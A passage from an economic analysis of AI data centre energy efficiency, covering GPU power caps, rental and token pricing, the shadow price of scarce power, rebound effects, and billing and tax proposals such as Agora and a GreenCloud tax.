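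The result is sensitive to *β*. With *β* = 3 and the same fixed power, the saving would be only 5.5%. Apartsin and Aperstein limited *β* to a maximum of 8 when fitting their curves, and 41 of the 173 fits reached that limit, so the exponent is uncertain for the steepest curves. They choose the cap directly from the measurements, so this uncertainty doesn't affect their choice.

### What the cap costs a renter

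Take a job that needs one hour on a 700-watt card at full power. In the example with *β* = 8, the best cap is 400 watts and the job takes 1.28 hours. The card uses 0.51 kWh instead of 0.70, a saving of 0.19 kWh. At 8 cents per kWh that is worth 1.5 cents, but the extra 0.28 hours cost $0.73 in rent at $2.65 per GPU-hour. Even if the renter paid for the electricity on top of the rent, the price at which this cap breaks even would be

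$$\frac{\$0.73}{0.19\ \text{kWh}}\approx\$3.8\ \text{per kWh}$$

This is 48 times the assumed price. Counting the cooling saved at a PUE of 1.25 lowers the figure only to about $3.1. Using the A100's measured saving of 29% and slowdown of 1.24 instead, without cooling, also gives about $3.1.

A gentler cap adds less rent for each kilowatt-hour saved. In this example, even a tiny slowdown would save the renter money only if electricity cost more than about $1.26 per kWh, 16 times the assumed price. Under actual rental contracts, the renter doesn't receive the 1.5 cents saved on electricity, so running at full speed is cheapest at any electricity price. The cloud company would gain if the renter used the cap, because it would save the electricity and collect the extra $0.73 in rent.

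Apartsin and Aperstein likewise conclude that charging renters for each joule would be too weak an incentive. They calculate that a $12,000 A100 would have to run for 43 years before its electricity cost as much as the card.

Most of the energy saving also disappears when the measurement includes the rest of the server. In the worked example, the server's other components draw 4.6 kW, or 0.575 kW per GPU. If they keep drawing that much throughout the longer job, the totals per GPU are as follows.

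| | Full power, 700 W | Capped at 400 W | Capped at 482 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.00 h | 1.28 h | 1.13 h |
| Energy of the GPU | 0.700 kWh | 0.510 kWh | 0.545 kWh |
| Energy of the rest of the server | 0.575 kWh | 0.733 kWh | 0.649 kWh |
| Total energy | 1.275 kWh | 1.243 kWh | 1.194 kWh |
| Rent | $2.65 | $3.38 | $2.99 |

The 400-watt cap now saves only 0.03 kWh, or 2.5%, and would need an electricity price of about $23 per kWh to pay for itself. Adding 0.575 kW to the fixed power in the formula gives a best cap of 482 watts for the whole server. This cap saves 6.4% and breaks even at about $4.2 per kWh.

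The true saving is probably larger than this, because the 0.575 kW figure comes from the server's rated maximum. If the rest of the server drew 200 watts per GPU, the best cap would save 16%, which is within the range Apartsin and Aperstein calculated for the A100.

### When an owner should cap its GPUs

Apartsin and Aperstein recommend the energy-saving cap to companies that own their GPUs, since they pay for both the hardware and the electricity. That advice is right only if the company has spare GPUs. A $12,000 A100 that lasts four years costs 34 cents an hour. If the owner has to buy 24% more cards to make up for the lower speed, then for each hour of full-speed work it spends about 8 cents more on hardware and saves about 1 cent on electricity. The owner would break even only if electricity cost about $0.71 per kWh, which is much lower than the renter's break-even price but still far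 above industrial prices.

Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that the cost of extra GPUs arises once demand takes up all the existing ones. An owner with unused GPUs can slow them down without buying more. The servers probably stay on all day anyway, so a longer job doesn't increase the energy used by their other components, and none of the GPU's energy saving is lost.

How much the owner can save also depends on how much it loses from a delay. On the A100, capping saved a median of 13% of the energy when any increase in speed had some value and the operator wanted to keep 95% of that value. It saved 28% when an answer only had to arrive by a deadline.

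### Selling tokens

A company that sells tokens chooses the model, the hardware, the batch size and usually the power cap. If it owns the servers, it keeps any energy saving until competition forces it to lower its prices. At 5,000 tokens per second, the server in the worked example produces 18 million tokens an hour. Its electricity costs 5.7 cents per million tokens, and renting the server would cost $1.18 per million.

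Halving the energy per token therefore saves the seller 2.8 cents per million tokens if it pays the electricity bill, and nothing if it rents its GPUs by the hour. Doubling the tokens per hour saves 59 cents of rent per million tokens. A seller that rents has a strong reason to fill its servers, which also reduces the energy per token, but no reason to cap their power.

Using fewer tokens saves the buyer money and, with the same model and settings, generally saves energy too. But the bill doesn't help the buyer find an efficient seller, because it shows only a token count, which is a poor guide to energy use.

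The buyer can't easily verify the token count either. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens, and the seller could report four. The seller's revenue from that word and its reported tokens per joule would both double, although the server had used the same energy to produce the same text.

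If the seller had to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, a buyer could spot an implausible split. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is a hard computational problem, but Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a program that finds plausible splits that raise revenue by more than the program costs to run. They showed with open models that a seller could overcharge, and they don't accuse any company of doing so.

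### Who pays for hidden reasoning

Reasoning models generate tokens that the user may never see, and sellers can charge for them. Some services also generate several candidate answers and deliver only one. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies whether such billing leads companies to do more computing than users need.

Feng and Stiller ran 106 programming tasks on five model set-ups, first with one candidate answer per task and then with eight. The service delivered the first candidate that passed screening tests, or no answer if none did. They then reconstructed the bills for three of the set-ups from published prices. When the server handled one task at a time, going from one candidate to eight multiplied the bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the cost of computing by only 1.3 to 2.0. The server processes all eight candidates as one batch, but per-token billing charges for each as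 though the server had produced it alone.

Most of these costs are for GPU time, and Feng and Stiller estimated the energy from power ratings. The comparison therefore shows that sellers can profit from hidden computation, but not exactly how much more electricity that computation uses.

Whether a company wants to generate more hidden tokens also depends on how it pays for its servers. Feng and Stiller model a company that sells answers and a cloud provider that runs the AI. The table assumes both would still make a profit and that the cloud provider bears the cost of running the servers.

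| How the model company pays the cloud provider | Who chooses the amount of computing | Effect of more computing on that party, billed per token | Effect at a fixed price per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per GPU-hour | Model company | Gains if tokens bring in more than the GPU time costs | Loses |
| Per GPU-hour | Cloud provider | Gains if the hourly price exceeds its costs | The same |
| Fixed capacity fee | Model company | Gains | None |
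| Fixed capacity fee | Cloud provider | Loses | Loses |
| Share of revenue | Model company | Gains | None |
| Share of revenue | Cloud provider | Gains if its share exceeds its extra costs | Loses |

Charging users a fixed price removes the incentive to generate extra tokens, but it rewards saving computation only if whoever controls the computation also pays for it. A cloud provider paid by the GPU-hour still earns more when jobs run longer.

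For Qwen3.8, an open language model, with thinking switched off and revenue split equally between the two companies, the profitable choice was eight candidates under per-token billing and one under a fixed price. In one run of the 106 tasks, using eight candidates instead of one produced 19 more correct answers but also eight more wrong ones. Ignoring the harm from errors and waiting, eight candidates were worthwhile if a correct answer was worth more than about 10 cents to the user. If each wrong answer cost the user a dollar, the threshold rose to about 52 cents. A fixed price would save electricity here, but some users would lose answers worth more to them than the computing cost.

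More efficient servers can also lead to more hidden computation. Feng and Stiller found that processing several tasks together cut the additional GPU time for eight candidates by 12–76%. In their model, such a saving can make the cloud provider choose eight candidates where it previously chose one, or accept a request for eight that it would have refused. The provider didn't switch from refusing to accepting in any of the 896 scenarios they tested with measured costs.

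## Does a shortage of power reward efficiency when prices do not?

Electricity is cheap enough that most data centres gain little by using less of it. But a site that can't get any more electricity can use the power it saves to run more servers, so the value of a saving there depends on what the extra computing earns.

### The shadow price of power

The shadow price of power, which doesn't appear on any bill, is what one more unit of power would be worth to an operator at its power limit, minus what the supplier charges for it.

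The operator of a 100 MW site filled with about 7,800 of the servers in the worked example would pay about $70 million a year for electricity and rent out about $1.46 billion of GPU time. If the operator cut the energy per unit of work by 25% and kept output the same, the site would draw 75 MW and the operator would save $17.5 million a year. If the site kept drawing 100 MW and customers wanted the extra work, output would rise by a third, which would be worth about $485 million a year.

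That figure is income before the cost of any extra chips. Software that gets more work out of the same servers at the same power doesn't require any. But if the servers do the same work with less power, the operator has to buy a third more of them to use the freed power. At $33,875 per H100 including its share of the server, the price used earlier for hardware replacement, the 20,900 extra GPUs cost $708 million. In Epoch AI's cost model, each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to annual costs, so the GPUs cost $170 million a year. That leaves $315 million, still 18 times the saving on the electricity bill, before subtracting the cost of extra space and networking.

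The shadow price per kilowatt-hour, *λ*, is

$$\lambda=\frac{R-K}{P}-c$$

Here *R* is the hourly rent of a server ($21.20), *K* the hourly cost of buying it ($7.42), *P* its power including cooling (12.75 kW) and *c* the price of electricity ($0.08 per kWh). The shadow price is $1.00 per kWh, on top of the price the operator pays for electricity. If servers are already idle for lack of power, their purchase cost *K* no longer matters and the shadow price is $1.58 per kWh.

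A shadow price this high can make it profitable to cap the power of busy GPUs mildly, but the most profitable setting is still well above the most efficient one. In the earlier H100 example, the whole server used the least energy per job with GPUs capped at 482 watts. At the 100 MW site, that cap would allow 6.8% more work but require 21% more GPUs. The extra work would earn $99 million a year, and the extra GPUs would cost $105 million. A milder cap of 582 watts, which reduces speed by 5%, would allow 4.7% more work with 10% more GPUs, for a gain of about $16 million.

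Only a party that controls both the servers and the spare power gets this benefit. A colocation tenant on a flat rate can add servers within its reserved kilowatts, but a customer who rents by the GPU-hour can't, because the spare power goes to the cloud company.

### The token production function

A site gains from freed power only if power is what limits its output. *Position* expresses this as a token production function:

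$$\text{tokens per second}=\min\left(\frac{K}{c},\ \frac{P}{e}\right)\times U$$

In this formula, *K* is the computing rate of the chips in FLOP/s, *c* the FLOPs per token, *P* the power that reaches the computing equipment and *e* the joules per token. *U* is utilisation as the paper defines it, which accounts for losses such as queueing and uneven demand. The smaller ratio sets the output, so improving the other adds nothing.

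An operator can tell whether power or chips are the limit by comparing *P*/*K*, the joules available for each FLOP the chips can do, with *e*/*c*, the joules each FLOP needs. Power is the limit if *P*/*K* is less than *e*/*c*, and otherwise the chips are.

The answer depends on whether *K* is the peak or the realised throughput. The server in the worked example needs 3.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per useful FLOP. A 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.25 has 80 MW for its servers.

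| Servers installed | Site power if all are working | Picojoules available per FLOP, realised throughput | Limit | Picojoules available per FLOP, dense peak | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 76.5 MW | 4.2 | Chips | 1.7 | Power |
| 9,000 | 115 MW | 2.8 | Power | 1.1 | Power |

The site could run about 7,800 servers at once. If the test used the peak rate, it would show a shortage of power above about 3,100 servers.

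The formula also shows that using less energy per token raises output only until all the servers are working. If the site with 9,000 servers cut its energy per token by 25%, its output would rise by only 15%, because all its servers would then be working, with 14 MW left over. With the same cut, the site with 6,000 servers would save on its electricity bill, but its output would not rise.

*Position* gives an example in which the limit changes from power to chips, but its numbers don't support the change. The work needs about 9 picojoules per FLOP, and an H100 at peak throughput has only 0.7 available, so power is the limit. *Position* then says that chips become the limit if realised throughput is five to ten times lower. That raises the available energy to only 3.5–7 picojoules per FLOP, which is still below 9. The example also describes a model with about 65 billion weights but uses the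 FLOPs of one with 200 billion. With the FLOPs of the 65-billion-weight model, the work would need 27 picojoules per FLOP, and throughput would have to be 38 times below peak for chips to become the limit.

A more basic problem is that the 700 watts in the example is one chip's power draw, not a limit on a site's supply. If the power, the realised throughput and the energy per token all describe the same working chip, *P*/*K* equals *e*/*c* by definition. The test is informative only when *P* is the power available to a whole site and *K* is the realised throughput of everything installed there.

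The formula also assumes that chips can't substitute for power, which *Position* defends as a short-run approximation. Power caps are an exception, since they let an operator get more work from the same power by buying more chips.

### A price for computing that includes scarce power

Wholesale electricity prices in many markets vary by place and hour, and they rise where power lines are full. Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, extend this idea to AI. Their model decides which requests to serve, at which data centre, and which power stations to run, so that the value to users minus the running costs is as high as possible. The shadow prices of the limits then give a price for each request. Leaving out a small routing cost, it is

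$$\text{price of a request}=e\,(\nu+\mu_P)+a\,\mu_G$$

where *e* is now the energy the request uses, including cooling, and *ν* is the local price of electricity. *μ*ₚ is the shadow price of the site's power, *a* is the GPU time the request takes, and *μ*_G is the shadow price of GPU time. Pyltsov and Zeng divide the price into five components: grid energy, grid congestion, site power, GPU scarcity, and the spare capacity needed to answer on time.

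The study simulated three 25 MW data centres on a standard test grid, all running Llama 3.1 70B on H100s. It took the energy figures from the ML.ENERGY benchmark and the pattern of requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It then simulated disrupting one site for six hours in three different ways. The table shows the peak hour, and its last two rows cover all three sites.

| | Normal | Site power cut from 25 to 10 MW | 60% of GPUs fail | Power lines limited to 30% |
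|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price at the site, dollars per MWh | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.3 | 2,413 |
| Price of conversation, dollars per million tokens | 0.007 | 0.316 | 0.400 | 0.270 |
| Conversation requests served | 100% | 96.9% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Offline requests served | 100% | 76.3% | 72.3% | 86.2% |

When the site's power fell to 10 MW, the price of conversation rose 45-fold while the price of electricity fell slightly, so the shortage would not have shown up in an electricity bill. In the normal case, energy accounts for almost the whole price, which implies that a million tokens use about 0.12 kWh. At the shortage price of $0.316 per million tokens, another kilowatt-hour at the site would have been worth roughly $2.50.

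Under this pricing, a user whose request needed half the energy would pay half as much for scarce site power. When GPUs fail, the price depends mainly on GPU time, so saving energy helps the user only if the request also finishes sooner.

Pyltsov and Zeng call the simulation a toy example. They assume that demand falls by about 1% when the price rises by 1%, and they treat each hour separately, so users can't postpone work until power is plentiful. The price of $0.007 per million tokens would cover a seller's electricity but very little of the cost of its chips and buildings. The lowest price that the model's users will pay for conversation, based on posted prices, is $0.40. If a seller normally charged that and added the same 31 cents during the shortage, its price would rise by 77%, which is still a clear signal but far weaker than a 45-fold rise.

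### Does performance per watt determine revenue?

NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that the number of tokens a data centre can produce within a fixed power budget determines its revenue and profitability. The arithmetic is simple:

$$\text{revenue}=\text{price per token}\times\text{tokens per joule}\times\text{watts}\times\text{seconds}$$

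If the watts are fixed and the price doesn't change, doubling the tokens per joule doubles revenue.

Recent rents give the argument some support. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 per GPU-hour in late November. The October index for the H100 was $2.74. Ten H100s and seven B200s are each rated at 7 kW in total, but the H100s rent for $27 an hour and the B200s for $67. If each B200 costs about $45,000, as above, owning seven costs about $9 an hour. An owner short of power could therefore profit within months from replacing H100s with B200s, although the electricity savings alone wouldn't pay for the replacement. Some of the higher rent pays for things other than efficiency, such as the B200's larger memory.

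The argument is weaker at sites limited by something other than power. The table shows what the 25% cut in energy would be worth to the 100 MW site each year.

| What limits output | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|
| Power, with idle servers waiting | $485 million |
| Power, with more servers to buy | $315 million |
| Chips | $17.5 million |
| Floor space | $17.5 million |
| Customers | $17.5 million |

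A shortage of cooling works like a shortage of power, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Where chips are scarce, revenue depends on tokens per chip, and where floor space is scarce, it depends on tokens per rack. Newer hardware usually improves both of these measures as well as energy efficiency, but slowing the chips to save energy reduces tokens per chip and per rack.

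Price matters too. If many operators expand at once and rents fall by 25%, a third more output brings in no extra revenue.

NVIDIA also says that performance per watt "can't be gamed", but it is easy to choose a favourable figure. The company claims an advantage for the GB300 NVL72 over the H100's generation of up to 25-fold on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but up to 10-fold on Kimi K2.6. Software alone improved the result on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in a month, so the date of a comparison also matters.

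Similarly, its power-management software may allow up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget, as claimed, but they won't produce 40% more tokens if they run more slowly. In the power-cap example, if the rest of the server drew 200 watts per GPU, the most efficient cap would allow 43% more GPUs, but together they would do only 19% more work.

### Which limit binds in late 2026?

At the start of 2026, several well-placed sources identified chips as the bottleneck in AI computing. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes C.C. Wei, chief executive of the chipmaker TSMC, as saying that cloud companies had worked on their power supply for five or six years and now considered TSMC's silicon the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* described a shortage of processors and memory that followed earlier shortages of data centre power. Epoch AI had argued in December 2025 that power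 was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

One argument for this view fails because AI data centres had already consumed the electricity it treats as spare. Litowitz and colleagues conclude that hardware, not energy, was the limit in 2024, because that electricity could have produced about 350 times as many tokens as people used. The gap instead shows that the estimates of token use and energy per token are inconsistent, even after allowing for training.

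Evidence from later in the year points more to a shortage of powered buildings. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports delays or cancellations for nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centre capacity planned for 2026. Transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months. Sean (2026), in *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power*, reports that CoreWeave is running only about 1.7 GW of the 4.6 GW it has contracted. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply and that outside companies had delivered some capacity late.

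These reports don't always separate a shortage of electricity from unfinished construction. The difference matters because efficient servers can serve more customers at sites already running, but they don't help to complete a building. Some suppliers are trying to avoid the wait for new data centers. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, describes the chip company SambaNova selling air-cooled racks for buildings that already have power.

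If powered sites are the limit, unused chips should be piling up. *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) estimates that more than $200 billion of GPUs are sitting in warehouses, though this is an outside estimate by a prominent critic of the AI industry. Amazon, at least, seems able to install what it buys. Its chief executive said in October that it was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Chips are also still a constraint. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that high prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for the year.

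By late November, at least part of the rental market also showed signs of too few customers. The Information reported unsold servers. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, says that rents on multi-year contracts for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. It attributes the fall to new American export controls, which left more chips in the United States, and to higher financing costs and construction bottlenecks. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to.

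Only some rents have fallen. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12, but Elon Musk said prices for large training clusters were still rising. EconoTimes found that in the week to 28 November the B200, H100 and H200 became more expensive while the B300 became cheaper. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in a year, possibly because tight credit made it harder to buy new chips.

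The shadow price of power depends on GPU rents, which reflect how scarce working, powered GPUs are. If the rent in the worked example fell by 35%, the shadow price would fall by 58%, from $1.00 to $0.42 per kWh. At a rent of about $1.06 per GPU-hour, it would be zero. Cheaper chips would raise the shadow price, because an operator would spend less on the GPUs needed to use any spare power.

A shortage of finished sites with power is probably what most limits the largest cloud companies in late 2026, though shortages of chips and memory limit them nearly as much. Smaller companies with servers they can't rent out have little use for freed power. A power shortage therefore rewards efficiency only at some sites, and the reward can shrink by more than half within weeks.

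### Why total electricity use need not fall

At a site that uses all the power it can get, more efficient servers don't reduce electricity use. The 100 MW site still draws 100 MW but does a third more work. Economists call it a rebound effect when greater use cancels some or, as here, all of the expected saving.

The rebound can also be larger than the saving. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal worth using in more industries. *Position* and Litowitz and colleagues both predict that efficiency gains in AI will likewise increase its total energy use.

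Whether greater efficiency raises total electricity use depends on how far it lowers the price of computing. For the server in the worked example, halving the energy used per computation, with no other change, would cut the cost of computing by only 2.4%. Total electricity use would rise only if that price cut more than doubled demand. Demand would have to rise by about 29% for each 1% fall in price (an elasticity of about 29), which is implausible.

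But most efficiency gains also save GPU time, since faster chips and better software produce more tokens per hour. The price per token can then fall about as much as the energy per token, in which case electricity use rises if the elasticity is above 1. Scarce power has a similar effect. At a shadow price of $1.00, power makes up about 65% of the rent in the worked example, so saving power could lower prices much more.

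Token use has grown quickly, but token counts alone don't show whether electricity use has risen. *Position* reports that daily token use in China reached about 140 trillion by March 2026, roughly 1,000 times the level of early 2024. 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* reports that tokens processed on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, grew nearly 17-fold in a year. If Bedrock's energy per token fell only as fast as chip efficiency improves, at about 40% more output per joule each year, its electricity use would have risen 12-fold. If it fell as fast as the energy used by Google's median prompt, which dropped 33-fold in a year, electricity use would have halved.

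Total electricity use is better evidence, and it has kept rising. AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a projection that data centres' share of American electricity will triple from its 2023 level of 4.4% by 2028.

Efficiency didn't necessarily cause this growth. AI models also became much more useful over the same period, and companies might have built many of these data centres anyway. Measuring the rebound would require estimating how much electricity AI would have used without the efficiency gains, and none of these sources does that. Litowitz and colleagues say that demand rose sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, but they don't give usage figures from before and after.

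Forecasts have also overestimated demand before. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020 (Lovins, 2025). Lovins estimates that AI's technical efficiency improves roughly fourfold a year and warns that companies could overbuild by hundreds of billions of dollars. The unsold servers of November 2026 fit that warning better than the idea that cheaper computing always finds a buyer. However, a few weeks is too short to judge, since customers need time to develop new uses.

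In the longer run, efficiency could raise total electricity use by making each power connection more valuable. If developers earn a third more per megawatt, they can afford sites and power supplies that were previously too expensive. For now, slow grid connections and local opposition limit how many data centres they can build. Gillin cites a September 2026 survey in which three quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities.

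## Which changes to contracts, tariffs and rules would reward efficiency?

A shortage of power rewards efficiency at some sites but leaves other operators, and nearly everyone who rents from them, with little reason to save energy. Four questions help to judge proposals for changing that:

1. Does the reward reach whoever chooses the hardware and its settings?
2. Is it large enough to outweigh the cost of slower or newer chips?
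3. Can someone improve the measured figure without saving energy?
4. Does the change reduce the energy used per unit of work, or only alter who pays for it?

### Billing renters for electricity

A cloud company could list electricity separately on the bill. It would cut the rent of the server in the worked example from $21.20 to $20.18 an hour and charge for metered electricity at cost, including cooling. A customer drawing the full 10.2 kW would still pay $21.20 an hour. A customer that drew 10% less at the same speed would save 10 cents an hour, or about $890 a year per server. With a thousand servers, the customer would save about $890,000 a year, enough to pay several engineers.

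The charge falls on the right party, and a meter on a whole server is hard to manipulate. But the charge is far too small to make customers accept slower chips, since electricity would have to cost around $3 per kWh before the most efficient power cap saved a renter money. It also exposes customers to price changes. If electricity rose from 8 to 15 cents per kWh, the customer would pay 89 cents an hour more, whether or not it could save any energy.

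### A discount for capped GPUs

Apartsin and Aperstein suggest a cheaper rental tier for GPUs with a power cap. On the A100, the best cap cut energy per job by 29% and made each job take 1.24 times as long. If an H100 behaved the same way, the rent that leaves the customer's total bill unchanged would be

$$\frac{\$2.65}{1.24}=\$2.14\ \text{per GPU-hour}$$

This is a discount of 51 cents, or 19%. It compensates the renter for the extra hours but not for the delay, so it suits overnight jobs better than urgent ones.

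The operator gives up 51 cents an hour, and the GPU's average draw falls from 700 to about 401 watts, which frees 0.374 kW including cooling. The value of this power depends on whether the operator can use it for something else. At a site short of power, each freed kilowatt-hour brings in $1.66 if the operator already has idle servers that lack power, or $1.08 if it has to buy more servers.

| Operator's situation | Value of the freed power, per GPU-hour | Gain or loss after the discount |
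|---|---|---|
| Plenty of power, all GPUs rented | $0.03 | −$0.48 |
| Short of power, has to buy servers | $0.40 | −$0.11 |
| Short of power, has idle servers | $0.62 | +$0.11 |

An operator with too few customers can also afford the discount. The slower job takes extra hours that nobody else would have rented, so the operator collects the same total and saves about 2 cents of electricity for each hour the job would have taken at full speed.

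A milder cap is easier to finance. In the earlier example, capping an H100 at 582 watts slowed it by 5%, which requires a discount of 13 cents. The freed power would be worth 16 cents to an operator that has to buy servers and 25 cents to one with idle servers.

Apartsin and Aperstein's own figure for a site short of power is more optimistic. They calculate that one megawatt could run about 5,500 capped A100s, which would do about 50% more work than the uncapped cards the same megawatt could run. This calculation includes only the power the cards use. If the rest of the server drew another 100 watts per GPU, the gain at the same cap would be about 21%, and at 200 watts it would be 7%.

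Customers could take the discount and then raise the cap, so the operator would have to lock the cap or check the power readings. Jobs that never draw more than 401 watts are a harder problem. Their owners would get the 19% discount and run as fast as before, and the operator would save nothing. The operator could solve this by basing the discount on how far the cap reduces each job's power draw, but that would require a test run to measure the uncapped draw.

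Selling finished jobs by a deadline avoids the problem, because the cloud company chooses the power cap and pays for the electricity. Apartsin and Aperstein simulated this with 15 GPUs and a limited power supply. Giving each job the least power that met its deadline cut GPU energy per completed job by 18% to 45%, with larger savings at looser deadlines. They also calculated the best caps for 18 A100s sharing 60% of their rated power. With a separate cap for each card, 16 of the 18 jobs finished within 10% of their full-speed time, compared with six under one cap for all the cards.

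### Agora: charging for what a GPU does

Agora, the system that McDougall and colleagues propose, charges for three things a GPU does: arithmetic in its matrix circuits, traffic to its memory, and traffic to other GPUs. Software reads the chip's built-in counters about ten times a second. The customer pays a quarter of the normal rent for holding the server, and the rest depends on use:

$$\text{bill}=\text{normal rent}\times\left[0.25+0.25\left(\frac{u_1}{\bar u_1}+\frac{u_2}{\bar u_2}+\frac{u_3}{\bar u_3}\right)\right]$$

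Each *u* is the customer's average use of one resource, and *ū* is the average among the provider's current customers. On the server in the worked example, a customer with average use would pay $21.20 an hour, one with half the average use of every resource would pay $13.25, and one that left the server idle would pay $5.30. The bill can't exceed 1.5 times the normal rent, or $31.80 an hour for this server.

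Under Agora, extra use of any resource can only raise the bill, so pointless work never lowers it. The customer still has to trust the provider's records, because Agora doesn't prevent the provider from making them up.

McDougall and colleagues ran language models in 321 configurations on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Under Agora, the median bill would have been 0.74 times the flat rate, with a range of 0.26 to 1.50. They then simulated how customers with different budgets would respond. In markets where the only potential new customers were those the flat rate had priced out, the median change in the provider's revenue was −1.8%, and revenue rose in 32% of cases. It rose in 86% of cases when the provider served 15–30% of its possible market, but in 10% when it served over 60%. A small cloud company therefore has more reason to try Agora than a dominant one.

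Under Agora, a renter who caps power still pays more for using less energy, but the increase is smaller. If a capped job takes 1.24 times as many hours to do the same work, only the holding charge should grow, which adds 6% to the bill instead of 24%. The real increase could be larger, because the arithmetic counter measures how long the circuits are active, and a slower clock keeps them active for longer.

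Agora also gives customers less reason than a flat rent does to give back idle servers or to process requests in larger batches. A customer pays only a quarter of the flat rent for an idle server, and its hourly rate rises when it processes more requests together. For Llama 3 70B, going from four requests at a time to 32 raised the median bill from 0.81 to 1.47 times the flat rate. If the larger batch produced four times as many tokens per hour, the cost per token would fall by 75% under a flat rent but only 55% under Agora. This is a serious drawback because larger batches are among the most effective ways to save energy. Agora divides the cost of servers more fairly between light and heavy users, but it wasn't designed to reduce joules per token.

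### Energy taxes and carbon prices

A tax on electricity or carbon rewards every way of using less power, and operators can't avoid it by redefining their output. But the tax would have to be large to speed up hardware replacement. Replacing AI hardware a year or two earlier would take an average carbon price of $87 to $512 per tonne. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues found that replacement cycles of three years or less would require electricity to cost more than $0.71 per kWh in every country they studied. The required carbon price can be much higher in individual cases, such as $2,092 per tonne for an operator in Virginia training BERT to replace an A100 with a B200 after four years.

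A carbon price on electricity encourages operators to replace old chips, while one on manufacturing encourages them to keep old chips by making new ones more expensive. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues therefore recommend applying the carbon price to electricity where its use causes most of the emissions, and to manufacturing only where the grid is so clean that making the chips causes more.

Electricity taxes also don't reach customers who rent by the hour, except through higher rents.

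### A tax on inefficient servers

Pittl, Mach and Schikuta (2025), in *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing*, propose taxing rented computers according to the efficiency of the server they run on. They call it the GreenCloud tax:

$$\text{tax}=\text{price}\times\text{tax rate}\times k\left(1-\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}\right)$$

Here *s* is the server's work per watt in a standard benchmark, and *s*_min and *s*_max are the scores of the worst and best servers on the market. The government chooses the penalty *k*. The tax is zero for the best server and *k* times the normal rate for the worst.

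The example below uses three servers from the study, a tax rate of 10% and a penalty of 1.2. Under the study's assumption, the most efficient server costs 10% more to rent than the least efficient one.

| Server | Work per watt (benchmark score) | Price before tax | GreenCloud tax | Total | Total with an ordinary 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP ProLiant DL385 G5 | 498 | $10.00 | $1.20 | $11.20 | $11.00 |
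| Fujitsu PRIMERGY RX200 S7 | 4,722 | $10.36 | $0.80 | $11.16 | $11.39 |
| H3C UniServer R4900 G3 | 12,368 | $11.00 | $0.00 | $11.00 | $12.10 |

The ordinary tax widens the price gap in favour of the inefficient server, while the GreenCloud tax reverses it.

Pittl and colleagues simulated 60 customers negotiating with 15 providers. With an ordinary 10% tax, the six least efficient providers got all the business. They kept it under the GreenCloud tax with a penalty of 0.9, but lost it to the six most efficient providers at 1.2. The switch happens near a penalty of 1 because the simulation assumes that efficient servers cost 10% more, which matches the tax rate. If they cost 30% more, the penalty would have to be about three times as high. The simulation therefore confirms that the formula works as intended, but a government can't use the result to decide what penalty to set.

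The tax could easily be large enough to matter, since 10% of the rent on the server in the worked example is $2.12 an hour, twice the cost of its electricity. Customers would also pay it directly as part of the price. However, companies can generally reclaim value-added tax on what they buy, so to affect most AI customers it would have to be a separate, non-refundable tax. A successful tax also brings in little money. In the simulation, revenue fell from $250 to less than $50 when the penalty rose from 0.9 to 1.09.

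Measuring efficiency is the bigger difficulty. The benchmark scores describe ordinary processors, and a similar score for GPUs would depend on the number format and on whether it counted calculations skipped because they involve zeros. It would also ignore how the operator runs the server. A nearly idle H100 would be taxed less than a fully used A100, although the A100 would use far less energy per token. Pittl and colleagues acknowledge that idle time makes the score hard to calculate.

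They contrast their tax with one on each unit of processing power, which would encourage customers to use less computing but would charge efficient and inefficient servers at the same rate.

### Rebates per FLOP or per token

Rewarding output directly pays people to inflate it. Suppose a utility gave data centres a rebate for each operation their servers performed. An operator could collect the rebate by making an idle server multiply random numbers. With the power draw measured at Brookhaven, this would add about 61 cents an hour to the electricity bill. The server could run at 80% of peak speed because the work needs no useful result, and it would perform 23 × 10¹⁸ operations in that hour. The electricity would cost 2.7 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, compared with about 9 cents per 10¹⁸ useful operations for the server in the worked example.

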